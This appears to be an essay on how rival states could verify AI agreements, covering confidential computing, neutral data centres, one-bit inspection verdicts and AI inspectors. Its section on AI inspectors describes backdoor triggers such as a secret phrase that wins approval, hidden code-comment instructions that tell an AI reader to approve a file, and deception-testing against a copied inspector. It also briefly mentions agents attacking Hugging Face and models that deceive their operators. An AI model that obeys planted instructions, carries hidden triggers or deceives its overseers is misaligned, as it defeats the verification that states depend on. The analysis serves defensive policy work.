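Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs can settle only questions that someone can turn into a program. They can verify whether a model scored above 60 per cent on a fixed test, but not whether it would deceive its operators, because nobody has a test for that. Harack suggests that developers could use confidential computing to show that their models will not lie in their written reasoning, but no existing test can show this. Harack and colleagues doubt that zero-knowledge proofs can settle most questions about AI governance.

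The proofs also cover only the calculations that the inspected state submits. They cannot reveal a second data centre that it never declared.

### A neutral building and a one-bit verdict

For the hardest cases, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country. Both rivals would inspect its hardware and guard it together, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe the machines on its own, in case someone attacked the building.

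Long before anyone visited, the inspected state's equipment would produce commitments to the data as the state trained or ran its models at home, and send them to the verifier. The state would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where a computer would compare it with the commitments to check that nobody had substituted a cleaner version. Automated tests would follow.

If the tests left any doubt, a human inspector would go in. The inspector could ask for particular parts of the data or for summary figures, and the inspected state would approve or refuse each request through a voting system that ran on confidential computing. The inspector would then send both sides a one-bit judgment, yes or no. Harack and colleagues leave open how to send it, but mention one method that needs almost no technology, a flag visible from far outside the building.

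Inspectors would still remember what they saw. As a moderate precaution, Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. Their extreme option is for inspectors to live and work for years in places that have no outside communications and that the inspected state has checked. Inspectors could examine the most sensitive material early in their term and harmless material later, so that they have useful work while their knowledge goes out of date.

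Isolation has an advantage over fines and prison because it does not depend on the inspector's fear of getting caught. But few engineers who could earn millions elsewhere would accept it, and a democracy could hardly lock up an inspector who changed their mind after six months. Harack and colleagues call the extreme version of isolation unworkable in most situations and would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement. Even then, it would be wise to base the length of isolation on how long the secret stays valuable.

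The inspected state's right to refuse access is a more serious weakness. A single yes or no cannot distinguish "I found no violation" from "they would not let me look". The agreement could count a refusal as a failed inspection, but that would put strong pressure on an honest state with an unrelated secret to protect. A third signal for "could not tell" would probably be better. It would make refusals visible while raising the maximum information each verdict can carry only from one bit to about 1.6.

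People would also have to inspect the building. Harack and colleagues expect this to take a lot of work at first, then occasional visits when equipment changes, when the verifier raises a challenge, or at random. The inspectors would look at racks, cables and seals, which reveal much less than training code does. Harack and colleagues also suggest that rival technical teams design the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, and offer the public large rewards for finding flaws.

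### How much can a yes or no give away?

A hundred yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 100 bits, far too few to steal a model's weights.

A short secret is much easier to extract. Suppose the verifier wants to know how many chips a rival's army uses for AI, and the number is between one and a million. It could ask whether the number is above 500,000 and then keep halving the range. Twenty yes-or-no answers would be enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Five would reveal which of 32 training methods a laboratory uses.

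Fixing the questions in advance would not prevent this, because 20 fixed questions can reveal the number's 20 binary digits. The two states therefore have to agree on what the questions cover as well as how many there will be.

The safest questions are those that an honest state almost always passes. If the verifier expects a yes with probability *p*, the answer conveys on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

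bits. At *p* = 0.5 this is one full bit. At *p* = 0.99 it is only 0.08, so 100 such verdicts would give away about 8 bits between them. For a state that has promised to leave viral genomes out of its training data, "Did you leave them out?" is a question of this kind. "Does your model have more than 500 billion weights?" is not, unless the agreement limits the size of models.

Agreeing on the questions conflicts with the verifier's need to keep its tests secret. The two sides could agree openly on the subject and the scoring rule, while the verifier keeps the individual questions secret and combines all the answers into a single pass-or-fail result. The verifier would lose detail, but a failed test could lead to a closer inspection.

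A dishonest inspector could also use verdicts as a code. A hundred bits can spell about 21 letters, which is enough to name a training method. The inspector would have to give false verdicts, which a second inspector who repeated some of the work might notice. The timing of a verdict can also carry information, but announcing every verdict at a fixed hour would prevent that.

Failures to answer need the same care. Song shows that an observer can learn about a model's hidden calculations by counting the failures if those calculations affect whether the developer can produce a proof.

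### Could an AI system be the inspector?

An AI system could follow up on a suspicion as a person does, and its owners could erase its memory afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an AI system both sides trusted could evaluate models without revealing secrets, though they say this depends on the technology developing favourably. For company audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose letting AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to show the auditors.

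Inside a neutral data centre, an AI inspector could read all of a developer's training code and far more of the data than a person could. After it gave its verdict, both sides would watch the machines being wiped. Nobody would have to spend years in isolation. If either side doubted the verdict, they could rerun the same system on the same evidence.

The two states would struggle to find a system they both trust. If China built it, the Americans would worry that it would approve any dataset containing a secret phrase. Experts could not rule this out by examining its weights, since a well-hidden trigger is among the hardest things to find in a model. They could train a system together, but each state would then have to check all of its training data and code, which is the kind of inspection they wanted the system to perform.

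Rival states may not need a system that both trust. The verifier could bring an AI inspector that it built itself. The inspected state would not have to trust this inspector to keep secrets, provided that the building was sealed and only one agreed bit of information came out. Information barriers for warheads rely on the same principle.

The inspected state could still be falsely accused. A system built by its rival could report a violation that did not exist, and a single-bit verdict gives no reasons for the state to rebut. A verdict that reports a violation should therefore start a second stage, in which the AI inspector writes out its reasons inside the building and a neutral human inspector compares them with the evidence.

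The inspected state could also try to fool the AI inspector. It might hide instructions in a code comment telling any AI system that reads the file to approve it. If it had a copy of the inspector, it could test thousands of deceptions until one worked, which nobody can do with a human inspector. To prevent this, the verifier would have to keep its system's weights secret, and the inspected state would then be running a rival's secret program on its own data. Confidential computing is meant for this situation, but the program is far too large for the inspected state to understand by reading.

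There is little evidence yet on how well AI inspectors would perform against someone trying to deceive them. The outsiders who investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the transcripts. They found that the AI agents doing the analysis were often unreliable, even though nobody was known to have written the transcripts to deceive them. For now, AI systems seem more useful for helping human inspectors decide where to look than for judging whether a state has broken a treaty.

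### What could two governments start with?

Low-tech inspection could begin soonest. In a report they worked on at the research institute MIRI, Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. MIRI's *Summary* of the report says inspectors could do this "almost immediately with current technology". MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it may value an early, imperfect check more than most governments would. But its claim about timing is hard to dispute, since arms inspectors have counted objects and sealed rooms for decades.

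Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. This is true, but that access is least attractive where the secrets are most valuable. Letting a rival count chips reveals the size of a data centre, which satellites and electricity use may partly reveal anyway. If no automated check is ready and the rival is allowed to read the training code instead, it could gain several years of research.

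Baker and colleagues would combine human and technical methods. They propose three layers that rely on people (interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work), along with security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use and the like. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially, so the human layers would have to come first.

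If each layer had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and worked independently of the others, the three human layers would together catch 78 per cent of violations, and all six layers would catch 95 per cent. Real layers would be less independent than this. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

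Harack prefers computation because experts can inspect a program down to the last byte, which they cannot do with a person. He is right about secret data, but somebody also has to check the hardware the program runs on.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and level 2, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's word, is their near-term goal for leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes this level as "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support agreements between nations. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's access at Anthropic has since met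 some of the conditions for level 2, but a team that works at a company's invitation, and that the company can keep from seeing its model architecture, is still far from being able to rule out deception.

These proposals largely agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the field is small and the same people worked on several of them. Brundage also co-wrote the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues, Harack contributed to the paper on assurance levels, and Scher contributed to Harack's report. No state has tested any of these schemes against a rival.

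A first agreement between the United States and China could reasonably let inspectors count chips and seal equipment while keeping them away from code and weights. Confidential computing could be used to test commercial models, but military models might have to wait for a neutral data centre. Developers should still give the other side fingerprints of their weights and training data now, so that a future centre could check whether the files they bring are the ones they recorded. Otherwise, either state could spend the intervening years preparing a cleaner set of files.
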